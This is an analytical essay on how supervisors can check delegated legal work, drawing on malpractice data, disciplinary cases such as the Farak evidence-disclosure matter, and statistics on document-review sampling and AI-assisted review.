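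Whoever checks a deadline should not simply use the same program again. Above the Law (2011) reported a case in which an appeals court refused to excuse a late appeal by a lawyer who had relied entirely on a computer application to work out the deadline without fully understanding it. A colleague who repeated the calculation in the same application might well have got the same wrong date. Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *A Formula for Malpractice Risk Management* recommends that at least three people track each deadline and counts a solo lawyer's computer as one of the three. The computer stores the date more reliably than her memory does, but a simple calendar can't detect that she misread the court order.

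### Why lawyers still miss deadlines

According to LawToolBox, missed deadlines accounted for almost 40% of malpractice claims in the American Bar Association's 1995 survey and 33.78% in a later one. The association thought calendar software might partly explain the fall. But the later figure also includes procrastination and choosing the wrong procedure, which calendar software can do little to prevent. The next table excludes those errors and compares the rest with the association's 2019 data, as given in Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *2024 Annual Claims Report* (2024).

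| Share of malpractice claims | Survey after 1995 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know or work out the deadline | 7.09% | 6.57% |
| Did not enter it properly in the calendar | 5.19% | 7.40% |
| Did not react to the calendar | 4.35% | 2.54% |
| Total | 16.63% | 16.51% |

The total hardly changed. The share of claims that involved ignoring the calendar fell and the share that involved failing to enter the date rose, as one would expect if software became better at reminding lawyers but still depended on somebody to enter the deadline. Because these are shares, though, one type of error can appear to increase only because another has become rarer.

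Administrative errors, a broader group that includes clerical mistakes and procrastination, made up 28.5% of claims in the association's studies of 2000 to 2007, according to Pinnington (2015), and more than 20% in 2012 to 2015, according to Lawyers Mutual NC. The share was 19.59% in 2019, but ALPS Insurance's *How to Safeguard Your Law Practice from Current Malpractice Trends* puts it at nearly 25% for 2020 to 2023. Swiss Re Corporate Solutions' *ABA Profile of Legal Malpractice Claims Study 2020-2023* (2024) describes the latest increase as hard to explain, since many firms' calendars are now computerised.

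A single insurer's figures vary even more from year to year. At Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky, failures to calendar rose from 2.50% of errors in 2022 to 14.55% in 2023. With 120 and 110 matters reported in those years, the number of these failures seems to have risen from 3 to 16.

Firms that miss deadlines often have a calendar. The Law Society of Scotland's *When a diary system isn't a system* describes firms telling their insurers that they had a diary system but that "somehow or other" nobody had entered the case. Katz's 47 cases in Maryland are similar. A second person who checks every entry in the calendar will not find a missing one. She has to start from a list of the firm's open cases and check that each one's deadlines are in the calendar, much as reconciling a trust account starts from the bank's statement.

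Firms could also learn more from the errors they catch. The Law Society of Scotland's *No excuses for missing critical dates* asks whether heads of department record the deadlines that were met only because they intervened. With such a log, firms could count the successful checks that court and insurance records leave out.

### Errors that leave nothing to look up

Citation checks and calendars work when a reliable outside record exists and somebody compares the work with it. Other errors leave nothing in the finished work to compare with a record. LAWPRO's examples of inadequate investigation include failing to ask about a client's previous wills or a buyer's long-term plans for a property. A lawyer who fails to ask might still get every name and date in the documents right. This is a large gap, because inadequate investigation leads to more claims in Ontario than poor time management does.

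A checklist can help a supervisor catch some omissions. If the firm's form for a new will includes a question about earlier wills, she can see when the answer is blank, even if she knows little about wills. A false answer is harder to spot, and nobody will notice a question that the form leaves out.

A brief that accurately cites ten real cases also passes all five steps even if it omits the case that should decide the dispute. Commercial databases help because they list later decisions that cite a given case, one of which may have overruled it. But these lists can be long, and they differ between databases. The UNC Law Library found 289 decisions citing *Mata* on Lexis and 265 on Westlaw. A lawyer still has to judge which decisions matter, and a relevant case that cites none of the ten will not appear on any of the lists.

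Bad strategy is harder still to check mechanically. Whether a client should have accepted a settlement depends partly on how the trial would have gone, and if she accepted, there was no trial.

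## How far may a supervisor rely on someone who knows more?

A supervisor may have to trust a subordinate's work when no outside record can show whether it is right. Supervisors also trust subordinates when a record exists, because asking them is quicker than checking it. Gaziano (2023), in *In the Matter of Kris C. Foster & others*, explained for Massachusetts's highest court when such trust can reduce a supervisor's penalty. The case concerned three state prosecutors who had failed to hand over evidence that thousands of defendants could have used.

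### The worksheets in the chemist's car

Sonja Farak tested suspected drugs at a state laboratory in Amherst, and prosecutors used her results to convict people. In January 2013 police arrested her for tampering with samples, and they seized drugs and paperwork from her car. The state attorney general's office took over the case. John Verner, head of its criminal bureau, assigned it to Anne Kaczmarek, partly because she was already prosecuting another state chemist, Annie Dookhan.

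Any sign that Farak had been tampering for longer would help the people convicted on her results. Local district attorneys had prosecuted most of them, so the office's policy was to send the district attorneys everything relevant to pass on to the defendants. Verner told Kaczmarek to follow this policy, which she knew from the Dookhan case.

On 14 February a police sergeant, Joseph Ballou, searched the papers from the car and found mental health worksheets in which Farak described trying and failing to resist using drugs at work. He also found news articles from 2011 that she had annotated. The prosecutors believed her tampering had begun in late 2012, but these papers suggested it had begun earlier. Ballou emailed copies to Kaczmarek and Verner under the subject "FARAK Admissions". Verner later testified that he had not opened them, but the hearing officer in the disciplinary case did not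 believe him.

On 27 March Verner read Kaczmarek's memo proposing charges. Next to her mention of the worksheets he wrote "this paperwork NOT turned over to DAs office yet", which the hearing officer took as an instruction to send them. That day Verner also signed a letter to the district attorneys that enclosed 210 pages but not the worksheets. Kaczmarek sent two more packages in June and July, also without the worksheets, and Verner did not review either package.

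In September a judge ordered the office to go through Ballou's file and give the court any documents it wanted to withhold. Verner emailed Kaczmarek to ask what the file contained. Kaczmarek listed the worksheets among its contents, and at a meeting that day she told colleagues she believed everything in the file had gone out. Verner concluded that the district attorneys had the worksheets.

Two days later Ballou brought his file to Boston, and nobody read it. Kaczmarek expected someone else to do it. Verner assumed that Kris Foster, the lawyer responding to the judge, would read it with Kaczmarek. Foster assumed that Kaczmarek and Ballou would meet without her. She then wrote to the judge that every document in Ballou's possession had already been disclosed. Her sentence began "After reviewing Sergeant Ballou's file" and did not say who had reviewed it. The disciplinary board found that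 she had worded it vaguely to discourage further questions.

The judge refused to grant new trials, largely because the defendants could not show that Farak had been misusing drugs as early as 2011. In October 2014 a defence lawyer, Luke Ryan, finally inspected the seized evidence and immediately recognised what the worksheets meant. By then many more defendants had been convicted. The state eventually lost well over 8,000 cases.

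### Why the court reduced the penalty

In the Massachusetts Board of Bar Overseers' *Supplemental Report on Aggravating Factors, Mitigating Factors, and Recommended Sanctions* (2021), hearing officer Alan Rose recommended a public reprimand for Verner. The state's disciplinary prosecutors had asked for a suspension of a year and a day. The board settled on a three-month suspension, which one member considered "unduly lenient", according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Reservation and Report*. The court publicly reprimanded Verner, disbarred Kaczmarek, and suspended Foster for a year and a day.

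By then Verner accepted that he had violated Rule 5.1(b) by failing to follow up with Kaczmarek, and the court had to decide how serious the violation was. It held that reasonable, good-faith reliance on another lawyer can reduce the usual penalty but does not excuse the violation. Verner knew Kaczmarek as an experienced prosecutor who had done well on the Dookhan case. She had run the Farak case for nine months with no sign that she was breaking the rules, whereas the partners in *Kimmel* had received many warnings. Verner had also supervised her to some extent, by setting the disclosure policy, telling her to send the worksheets and asking about Ballou's file.

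The court mentioned that Verner managed more than 100 people, including about 50 lawyers, but did not list this among its reasons. Kelly and Chenail (2024), in *Supervisory Liability After Foster*, suggest that it may have shown how hard it was to watch them all closely. They doubt a law firm partner would receive the same leniency, because firms generally have more resources and fewer lawyers under each supervisor.

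The court was harsher than Rose on causation. Rose had found no causal connection between Verner's failure and the harm, because Kaczmarek had acted deliberately. The court said that supervisors may not assume that subordinates will always follow the rules, and that Verner's failure had contributed to the harm. It would have reprimanded him privately if not for that harm, his long experience as a supervisor and the notoriety of the case.

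### Should Verner have looked for himself?

The board had refused to count Verner's reliance in his favour, because it agreed with Rose that he should have checked. The disciplinary prosecutors argued in the Massachusetts Office of the Bar Counsel's *Bar Counsel's Consolidated Brief on Appeal and Request for Oral Argument* (2021) that the same reliance could not sensibly be both the violation and an excuse for it. That argument goes too far, because a supervisor who asks and believes a false answer has failed less badly than one who never asks, even if both should have checked.

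But the dates weaken Verner's excuse. He wrote his note in March, and Kaczmarek did not give her assurance until September. For more than five months he had no answer to rely on because he had not asked.

Kaczmarek's experience also had little bearing on what Verner needed to know. He could judge the worksheets as well as she could, and he had copies on his computer. He only needed to find out whether anyone had sent them to the district attorneys, and he or an assistant could have checked by looking through the June and July packages. Reading Ballou's file would have been less useful, since it may not have contained the worksheets, and finding them there would not have shown that the district attorneys had them too.

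Verner could not have traced every document in every case, but he had singled out this one himself, in a case his office knew was important. After Ryan found the worksheets, Verner personally went through all the Farak material, and the office released 289 more pages two weeks after Ryan's visit. He could probably have checked two packages in 2013, given that he was able to review all the material in 2014.

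The disciplinary prosecutors also argued that the lack of motions should have made Verner suspicious, because defendants who had received the worksheets would have flooded the courts with them. The court rejected this because nothing in the record showed that he should have expected a flood. That seems fair to Verner, but the prosecutors' reasoning is useful for a supervisor who can't inspect the work directly. The supervisor can ask what would happen if a subordinate's report were true, and then check whether it has happened.

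### Gleason, McDonald and Foster

The court contrasted Verner with lawyers who had less reason to trust a colleague. In *Matter of Gleason* (2012), a lawyer reviewed a legal complaint written by an associate but did nothing to have it corrected or filed before the time limit expired. For seven years he did not discuss the case with the associate or check its status, and he repeatedly told the clients that it was proceeding. The associate had not misled him. In *Matter of McDonald* (2002), the lawyer received reports on a case's progress, but the board found that he had placed "too much trust in his friend and colleague".

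These cases show three fairly distinct situations: Gleason never asked, McDonald believed a friend too readily, and Verner asked an experienced subordinate who misled him. The penalties reflect these differences less clearly. Gleason and Verner both received public reprimands, even though the court considered Verner's conduct more excusable. Their penalties matched largely because Verner's failure contributed to far greater harm.

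Lawyers can also rely on people who are senior to them. Foster had never responded to a subpoena before. Her supervisor, Randall Ravitz, told her everything had been turned over, and he approved her letter to the judge. The court accepted her reliance on Ravitz and Kaczmarek as reasonable but gave it less weight than Verner's. She had signed a statement to a judge, and she had added the claim about reviewing the file, which neither Ravitz nor Kaczmarek had told her. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Cranford trusted citations from senior colleagues, but he too had signed the result himself.

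### Why experience can hide errors

Kelly and Chenail call it ironic that Kaczmarek's experience counted against her and in favour of her supervisor. Both are fair judgements about blame, because experienced prosecutors should know better and supervisors have more reason to trust them. But supervising experienced people more lightly can let more of their errors through.

Suppose a new lawyer makes errors in 10 out of 100 tasks and her supervisor catches 80% of them, so two get through. An experienced lawyer makes errors in only three out of 100, but the supervisor checks her work lightly and catches only 20%, so about 2.4 get through. The figures are invented, but they show how relaxing supervision can cancel out the whole benefit of a better subordinate. The experienced lawyer's errors may also do more harm, since she probably gets the more important cases.

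Experience is also better evidence of skill than of honesty. Kaczmarek's work on the Dookhan case showed Verner that she knew how to disclose evidence, but he could infer much less from it about whether she would admit failing to disclose it. A skilled subordinate who wants to mislead her supervisor may be especially hard to catch, because she knows which answers will satisfy him.

Most of an expert's work probably needs less review than a beginner's, and the time saved is a large part of the reason for hiring an expert. But the supervisor should still check the few facts that matter most, particularly if checking them takes an hour and no expertise. Verner could have trusted Kaczmarek's view of how to charge Farak and still asked to see the letter that enclosed the worksheets.

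### Must a lawyer be able to judge the work she delegates?

Bar associations considered this question in the 2000s, when American lawyers began sending research and drafting to companies abroad, especially in India. Their ethics opinions are advisory and do not bind courts. The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2006-3 allows lawyers to send work to people abroad who have no American licence, if the lawyers supervise them rigorously. It suggests obtaining a résumé, checking references, interviewing the person and staying in touch during the assignment to make sure the person understands it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 08-451 (2008) also advises checking references and backgrounds, and suggests that a lawyer may sometimes need to visit the company.

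These precautions help a lawyer choose a competent helper, but they are much less useful for judging whether a particular piece of work is right. Verner had watched Kaczmarek handle a similar case, which was better evidence of her competence than any résumé.

The San Diego County Bar Association's Legal Ethics Opinion 2007-1 is more demanding. It concerns a small firm that sent research and drafting for an intellectual property lawsuit to an Indian company. Under this opinion, the American lawyer has to know enough about the subject to judge for himself whether the work is competent. Otherwise he can't adequately supervise it, however good the company's references are.

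The San Diego opinion seems right about legal work that lawyers will sign and present as their own, but applying it to everything they delegate would be unworkable. A trial lawyer can't be expected to become an appraiser before hiring one, and she doesn't present the appraiser's valuation as her own. The appraiser can testify about it, and the other side can question him and call its own appraiser.

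The comments to Model Rule 1.1, which requires competence, give lawyers another option. A lawyer can take on an unfamiliar kind of case by bringing in another lawyer who is competent in that field. The client then has at least one lawyer who can judge the work and is accountable for it. But the first lawyer still has to decide whether to believe the second, and how well the arrangement works depends on how good the second lawyer is.

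### The tax lawyer at Jenkens & Gilchrist

Jenkens & Gilchrist, a medium-sized Dallas law firm that wanted to grow, hired a specialist whose work few of its partners could judge. Paul Daugerdas, a Chicago lawyer, sold tax shelters, arrangements for reducing tax, to wealthy clients in return for a share of the tax they saved. According to former partners quoted by LawFuel, he told the firm in 1998 that he could bring in as much as $6 million a year. None of the firm's lawyers brought in nearly that much by billing for their time.

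Part of his work was writing opinion letters, in which a lawyer gives a formal view on whether an arrangement is legally sound. Neither a client nor a partner who practises another kind of law can easily tell a good opinion from a bad one.

In March 2007 the firm admitted to developing and marketing fraudulent tax shelters, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *U.S. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement with Jenkens & Gilchrist* (2007). It closed two days after prosecutors announced the agreement. Federal appeals judge Easterbrook later wrote that Daugerdas's opinion letters had led to the firm's demise and cost it more than $75 million in penalties. Daugerdas went to prison, and a court rejected his challenge to the sentence, according to the tax blog Taxgirl.

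Federal Tax Crimes (2011), a blog about tax prosecutions, asks where the firm's gatekeepers were. The other partners had the authority to reject his opinions or make him leave, but his fees were helping to expand a business they shared in. Anyone who objected would have had to persuade colleagues to give up that money over a legal question on which he was the expert. A partner with no tax training could hardly have won that argument, and even a tax lawyer at the firm would have been challenging its most profitable practice.

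Leaving the firm was not an easy alternative. Partners who left after the autumn of 2004 did not get back the money they had put into the firm, according to the ABA Journal's *Some Ex-Jenkens Partners Lost Capital Cash*. One former partner said this probably discouraged people from leaving, though by 2004 the problem was already several years old.

A partner who knew nothing about tax could still have noticed how much money was involved. According to the indictment described in the ABA Journal's *Three Ex-Jenkens Partners Indicted for Work on Questionable Tax Shelters*, Daugerdas made $95.7 million in fees over four years, or about $24 million a year, four times the revenue he had promised. Fees that high were a reason to pay somebody outside the firm to examine the tax opinions, though they didn't prove fraud, since good specialists are expensive.

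A non-specialist could also have asked how the shelters worked. Easterbrook described a shelter that Daugerdas designed for himself as being, like many others, "complex in detail but simple in principle". The shelters produced losses that clients could set against their income. A partner could have asked whether the clients had really lost that money. The answer would not have been conclusive, because tax law sometimes allows deductions for losses that cost the taxpayer no cash. But if Daugerdas could not explain in a few sentences why the law allowed these deductions, the partner could have taken that specific question to another tax lawyer.

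Daugerdas's own use of a shelter should not have reassured anyone. He might have believed in his advice, but he might equally have expected nobody to examine it.

### What can stand in for understanding?

A supervisor who can't evaluate a specialist's reasoning can ask for source documents, hire a second specialist or require a committee's approval. Asking the specialist for a longer explanation is less reliable, because a clear and confident explanation can persuade the supervisor of a wrong answer. The same can happen with explanations from AI systems.

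Checking source documents is the remedy with the best evidence, though that evidence comes from individual cases. The packages sent to the district attorneys would have shown Verner that the worksheets were missing, and genuine bank statements would have shown Peter Galasso that his clients' money was gone. Both supervisors accepted a subordinate's account of a document instead of checking the document itself. Checking documents works for factual claims, such as whether someone sent a letter or made a payment. It would have helped less at Jenkens & Gilchrist, where a partner could have read every contract behind a tax shelter and still not known whether the tax opinion was right.

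A second specialist can assess that kind of judgement if he has no stake in the answer. At Jenkens & Gilchrist, a tax lawyer from another firm, paid a fixed fee whatever he concluded, would have been more independent than a partner who shared the profits. He would also have needed the underlying contracts, because Daugerdas could have left the weak points out of a summary. Someone other than Daugerdas should have chosen him, because a specialist who picks his own reviewer can pick one who agrees with him.

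The Farak case offers some evidence that a second reader helps, although Ryan was an opponent with a strong interest in finding something. He recognised the worksheets' importance as soon as he saw them, and he could have seen them more than a year earlier. In September 2013 a local prosecutor asked Ballou to let defence lawyers view the evidence, but Kaczmarek refused because she did not want them going through it "on a fishing expedition". A subordinate should not be able to decide whether anyone else sees the evidence for her own claims.

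Even a good second reader doesn't help if the supervisor lets the person under suspicion deal with the reader's findings. Peter Galasso did this when an accountant questioned the Barons' account.

Some law firms require a second partner to read every formal opinion letter before it goes out, or send difficult ones to an opinion committee of senior partners. A committee can develop expertise by reviewing many letters, and a profitable colleague will find it harder to ignore a refusal from several senior partners than a complaint from one. But apparently nobody has published a count of the errors that committees or second partners catch, or a comparison of firms that use them with firms that don't, so the case for them rests mostly on common sense.

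Partners on an opinion committee share the firm's profits, so they have some of the same reasons as the letter's author to want a lucrative opinion approved. If none of them knows the field, they may check the letter's form and defer to its author on the substance. A second partner may also read a tax expert's letter less carefully because an expert wrote it, much as Lunsford relied on Reeves at Butler Snow. A firm could reduce these problems by giving the committee a budget for outside specialists and requiring its written approval before a letter goes out. The firm would also have to compare the letters clients received with the committee's list of approved letters, since a lawyer who expects a refusal may not submit the letter.

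## What can a sample show about work too large to read?

Most of Daugerdas's partners lacked the expertise to judge his tax opinions. In document review, a lawyer can usually judge each document but doesn't have time to read them all.

When the other side in a lawsuit requests documents, the lawyer must find the relevant ones and hand them over, except those she may withhold as privileged, such as confidential legal advice to her client. Under Rule 26(g) of the federal civil rules, she must sign the response to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that it complies with the rules. Junior lawyers, contractors or software usually do most of the sorting. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, cite a case in which about 24,000 of 322,524 collected documents were handed over, at a total cost of $791,700.

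### Believing 75% and finding 20%

Lawyers measure a search by its recall, the share of all the relevant documents that it finds, and its precision, the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. Suppose a collection holds 100 relevant documents and a search returns 50 documents, 40 of them relevant. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. A lawyer who reads those 50 can work out the precision but not the recall, because she doesn't know that the search missed 60 relevant documents.

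Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit with almost 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, in an IBM search system. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into keyword searches. The lawyers insisted on finding at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, and they asked for more searches until they could state in writing that they were satisfied. Blair and Maron measured the results for 40 of the requests and found that average precision was 79%, but average recall was only 20%.

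To find out what the searches had missed, the researchers drew random samples from parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers graded the samples without knowing where they came from. This method didn't count relevant documents elsewhere in the collection, so true recall may have been even lower than 20%.

The lawyers could not tell that documents were missing because they saw only what the searches found, and nearly four fifths of that was relevant. The missing documents used words that nobody had thought to search for. For example, the lawyers wanted everything about an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. But people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, had called it a "situation" or a "difficulty". The search may therefore have been worst at finding some of the most important documents.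 In another search, the researchers spent over 40 hours following one device through the files under five different names, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

The lawyers knew the case and could recognise a relevant document with almost perfect consistency, but they couldn't remember 350,000 pages or predict how everyone had phrased things. They also had to keep the results short enough to read, so they required several words to appear together. In Blair and Maron's example, a search requires five words. If the searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each word, and each word has a 70% chance of appearing in a relevant document, the search will find a given relevant document only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

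The paralegals were probably not to blame either. When the lawyers repeated five of the searches, their average recall was 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reports an objection from the computer scientist Gerard Salton that broader searches would have found more relevant documents, but also more irrelevant ones. That is plausible, but the lawyers thought they already had enough, so they saw no reason to broaden their searches.

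### Testing the discarded pile

A lawyer can estimate what a search missed by reading a random sample of the documents it discarded. This is called an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant.

Suppose a search finds 8,400 relevant documents and discards 900,000. A lawyer reads 3,000 of the discards, chosen at random, and finds that 12 are relevant. The elusion rate is 12 ÷ 3,000, or 0.4%. If the whole pile is like the sample, the search missed 0.4% of 900,000, or about 3,600 documents. That makes about 12,000 relevant documents in total, so recall is 8,400 ÷ 12,000, or about 70%.

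The search in this example missed three in ten of the relevant documents, even though its elusion rate was only 0.4%. When relevant documents are rare, almost all the documents a search leaves behind are irrelevant, even if the search was poor. A supervisor who hears only the elusion rate should therefore ask how many relevant documents the search found and how many documents it left behind.

The estimate is also rough, because another sample of 3,000 might easily have contained 8 relevant documents or 17. The 95% confidence interval is about 1,900 to 6,300 missed documents, which corresponds to recall between 57% and 82%.

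If the sample had contained no relevant documents, the lawyer couldn't conclude that the search had missed nothing. Even if 0.1% of the pile were relevant, she would have about a 5% chance of drawing 3,000 documents without seeing one. So the 95% upper bound on the share of relevant documents in the pile is about 0.1%, or 900 missed documents, and recall could be as low as 90%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the sample size, gives the same bound. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", a 1983 medical article on this problem by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

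Sample size matters less than lawyers have sometimes supposed. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. But 2% of the 900,000 discards in the example is 18,000 documents, more than twice as many as the search found. The margin is much narrower when elusion is low. At 0.4% it would be about a quarter of a percentage point, which is still roughly 2,300 documents in either direction.

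A test is much weaker if the team repeats it until it passes. According to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), many review teams draw a sample when they think they have finished. Under a common rule, they stop if it contains no relevant documents, and otherwise they use it to train the software further and try again later. Suppose 0.1% of the discards are relevant and each sample has 1,000 documents. Each sample then has a 37% chance of containing no relevant documents, and the chance that at least one of three will contain none is 75%, even if the search has not improved. A supervisor should therefore ask how many tests the team ran before the one it is reporting.

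American courts have discussed elusion tests in several discovery disputes but have not set a minimum recall. In a 2024 case against Uber, cited by Ahmadia and colleagues, the court required the company to disclose its recall but declined to say what percentage would be enough.

### Common errors and rare disasters

The same arithmetic applies to other defects, such as a privileged document a reviewer failed to mark. If a share *p* of the documents has the defect, each document in a sample of *n* has a 1 − *p* chance of being free of it. The chance that all *n* are free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one defect is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This assumes that the pile is much larger than the sample and that the reader recognises the defect.

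| How common the defect is | Sample of 100 | Sample of 3,000 | Sample of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99.4% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 95.0% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 25.9% |

A supervisor can discover in an afternoon that one document in 20 is wrongly marked. But if a defect affects one document in 100,000, a pile of 900,000 contains nine of them, and she would probably miss all nine even if she read 30,000 documents. By this formula, she would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

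This is a serious weakness when the rare documents matter most. If a single memo shows that a company knew its product was dangerous, missing it could do more harm than missing 3,600 routine emails. An elusion test counts the memo as one document, the same as a lunch invitation that mentions the product. A reviewer can use a sample to estimate how often errors occur, but can learn very little from it about the worst one.

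A supervisor who can describe a possible disaster should search every document for it. She could search everything about to go to the other side for the names of the client's lawyers, much as Morgan Lewis checked every citation in Butler Snow's dockets. Ahmadia and colleagues mention a 2023 case, *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, in which running one additional search term on the discarded documents raised doubts about an elusion test. Such searches depend on guessing the right words, which is the weakness Blair and Maron found. They work best for things with a predictable form, such as names and account numbers.

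### Two releases of confidential documents

In 2011 the plastic-pipe maker J-M Manufacturing sued McDermott Will & Emery, the law firm that had defended it against claims about the quality of products it sold to federal and state governments. J-M alleged that McDermott supervised a review of about 250,000 of its electronic records and that 3,900 privileged documents went to the other side by mistake, according to CloudNine's *eDiscovery Case Update*. Above the Law reports that the federal government received the documents and passed them to the lawyers for a whistleblower in the case.

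J-M blamed contract lawyers, whom firms hire temporarily to sort documents. Its complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *Malpractice Suit Targets Quality of BigLaw's Temporary Lawyers*, alleged that McDermott's own lawyers "negligently performed limited spot-checking" of the contract lawyers' work. McDermott denied this. It said that J-M had hired the contract lawyers itself and couldn't identify the documents that had allegedly harmed it.

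If J-M's numbers are right, these documents were about 1.6% of the records reviewed. A random sample of 300 records would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them. So the alleged error was common enough to catch with a small sample, if the firm chose the documents at random and the reader could recognise privileged material. A spot check may not meet one or both of these conditions, for example if the checker opens whichever files are at the top of the list.

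Wells Fargo's 2017 release of customer data had a different cause. The bank had received a subpoena for emails in a dispute between two brothers who had worked there. According to Mintz's *Monkey See… Now, How NOT To Do* (2017), an outside vendor searched four mailboxes, and the bank's lawyer, Angela Turiano, reviewed the resulting 2,500 or so emails. On 6 July she sent documents to a lawyer for one of the brothers. They contained confidential information on about 50,000 customers, including Social Security numbers and investment details.

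Turiano had not realised that her review software displayed only a limited number of documents at a time. She thought she had a complete set but "only reviewed the first thousand documents", according to her affidavit, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo Data Breach Was Blunder by Lawyer* (2017). She also misunderstood what the vendor would do, so passages she had flagged for redaction went out unredacted, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer's e-discovery error led to release of confidential info*. No confidentiality agreement covered the documents, and the bank had to go to court to get them back.

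At first she was certain she had read everything. When opposing counsel reported the problem two weeks later, she replied by email that she had personally reviewed the thousands of emails the vendor provided, and that he had "no idea" what he was talking about. Mill Lane Management's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Order to Show Cause* (2017) quotes her reply. Her confidence seems to have been sincere, but it was no better as evidence than the written statements of Blair and Maron's lawyers.

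The documents had even undergone a spot check, according to the blog Ride the Lightning. A sample can only represent the collection it comes from. Turiano would have learned nothing about the rest of the documents from even a perfectly random sample of the thousand on her screen. She could probably have found the problem by comparing the number of documents the vendor had delivered with the number she had marked. Searching the outgoing files for anything formatted like a Social Security number would also have exposed it, and neither check required any knowledge of banking.

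### Is it safer to have people read everything?

Many lawyers once considered it safest to have a person read every document. Grossman and Cormack tested this using the TREC Legal Track, a US government project that compared ways of searching legal documents. In 2009 the participants searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for documents that matched mock requests. Law students and professional reviewers graded samples by hand, participants could appeal the grades, and a senior lawyer made the final decision.

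Grossman and Cormack used those final decisions to score the people who graded by hand and two teams that combined software with human review. Across five requests, the teams with software averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision. The people grading by hand would have averaged 59.3% recall and 31.7% precision if they had read the entire collection. The difference in precision was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. On average, members of the software teams read only 1.9% of the documents.

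Few of the errors in the manual review were close calls. The researchers examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected on two of the requests. They classed 65% of the rejections as plain mistakes, 31% as misreadings of the instructions, and 4% as debatable. One reviewer, looking for documents about the destruction of evidence, rejected an email whose author planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". Fatigue and boredom are likely explanations.

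The comparison favoured software in some ways. Eleven teams took part in 2009, and Grossman and Cormack chose the two they considered most likely to beat manual review. Cormack's own university team handled four of the five requests. The results show that a good team with software could do better than ordinary reviewers, but not that software usually did. Still, they are strong evidence against treating a full manual review as the standard of correctness. According to the overview of the 2011 Legal Track, quoted by CloudNine, several such efforts had reached recall about as high as the available methods could measure.

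### Language models as reviewers

Earlier review software learned what was relevant from examples that people had marked, whereas a language model can follow written instructions. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of the two methods on 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. The task required some legal judgement, because a document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

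*Results Are In* reports that a language-model tool called aiR for Review had recall of 88% and precision of 29%, while a team of 24 reviewers using older software had recall of 64% and precision of 39%. The language model needed about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team. Keeling, who co-wrote the study, published this summary on the website of Relativity, which sells both aiR for Review and the older software.

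Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the two recall figures measured different tasks. The language model's choices counted as final, but the older software's choices counted only if a junior reviewer agreed. The next table gives recall when both tools are treated alike.

| Who makes the final decision | Language model | Older software |
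|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 88% | 97.2% |
| Junior reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |

The older software's 97.2% is less impressive because it had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, which Cormack and Grossman consider too many to be practical. They also tested a method of their own, which learned from only 2,000 of the junior reviewers' decisions and performed about as well as the language model. They have an interest in methods they developed, but their main point doesn't depend on that, because the table shows that most of the apparent advantage came from letting the junior reviewers reject documents in only one of the two processes.

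The study covered one famous case, so the results may not carry over to an obscure dispute. Courts had also said little about using generative AI to decide which documents are relevant, and Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) observed that no authority had yet declared it reasonable. The evidence suggests that language models can save a lot of human time on this kind of task without finding fewer documents, but the study doesn't establish that they find more.

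The most useful result for supervisors is that the human team's own quality check overestimated how many of the relevant documents the team had found. The team sampled the discarded documents in the standard way and estimated that it had found 100% of the relevant ones, according to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*. A random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64%. Cameron explains that the standard check could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected, because these had gone back into the software as training examples. Cormack and Grossman's figures support this explanation, since the older software had sent the reviewers 97.2% of the documents that the study's expert considered relevant. Nearly all the losses therefore happened when reviewers rejected those documents. Like Turiano, the team was checking only part of the collection. A supervisor should sample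 everything that went into the process, including documents that a person has already rejected.

### Who grades the sample?

Every recall figure also depends on someone's judgment of what is relevant. In the Redgrave study, one expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. The researchers then showed him the language model's reasons for selecting 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant, and he changed his mind about ten. If those ten were relevant, he had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents (10 of 83) on his first reading.

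Keeling takes this as a sign that AI can help experts catch their own mistakes. Cameron points out that the model's explanations may instead have persuaded the expert to make new ones. Both explanations seem plausible. No second expert judged the ten documents, and nobody tested whether the model could also persuade him to change his mind about documents he had marked relevant. But the expert kept his original decision, or at most called the document borderline, in 141 of the 151 cases, so he was not simply deferring to the model.

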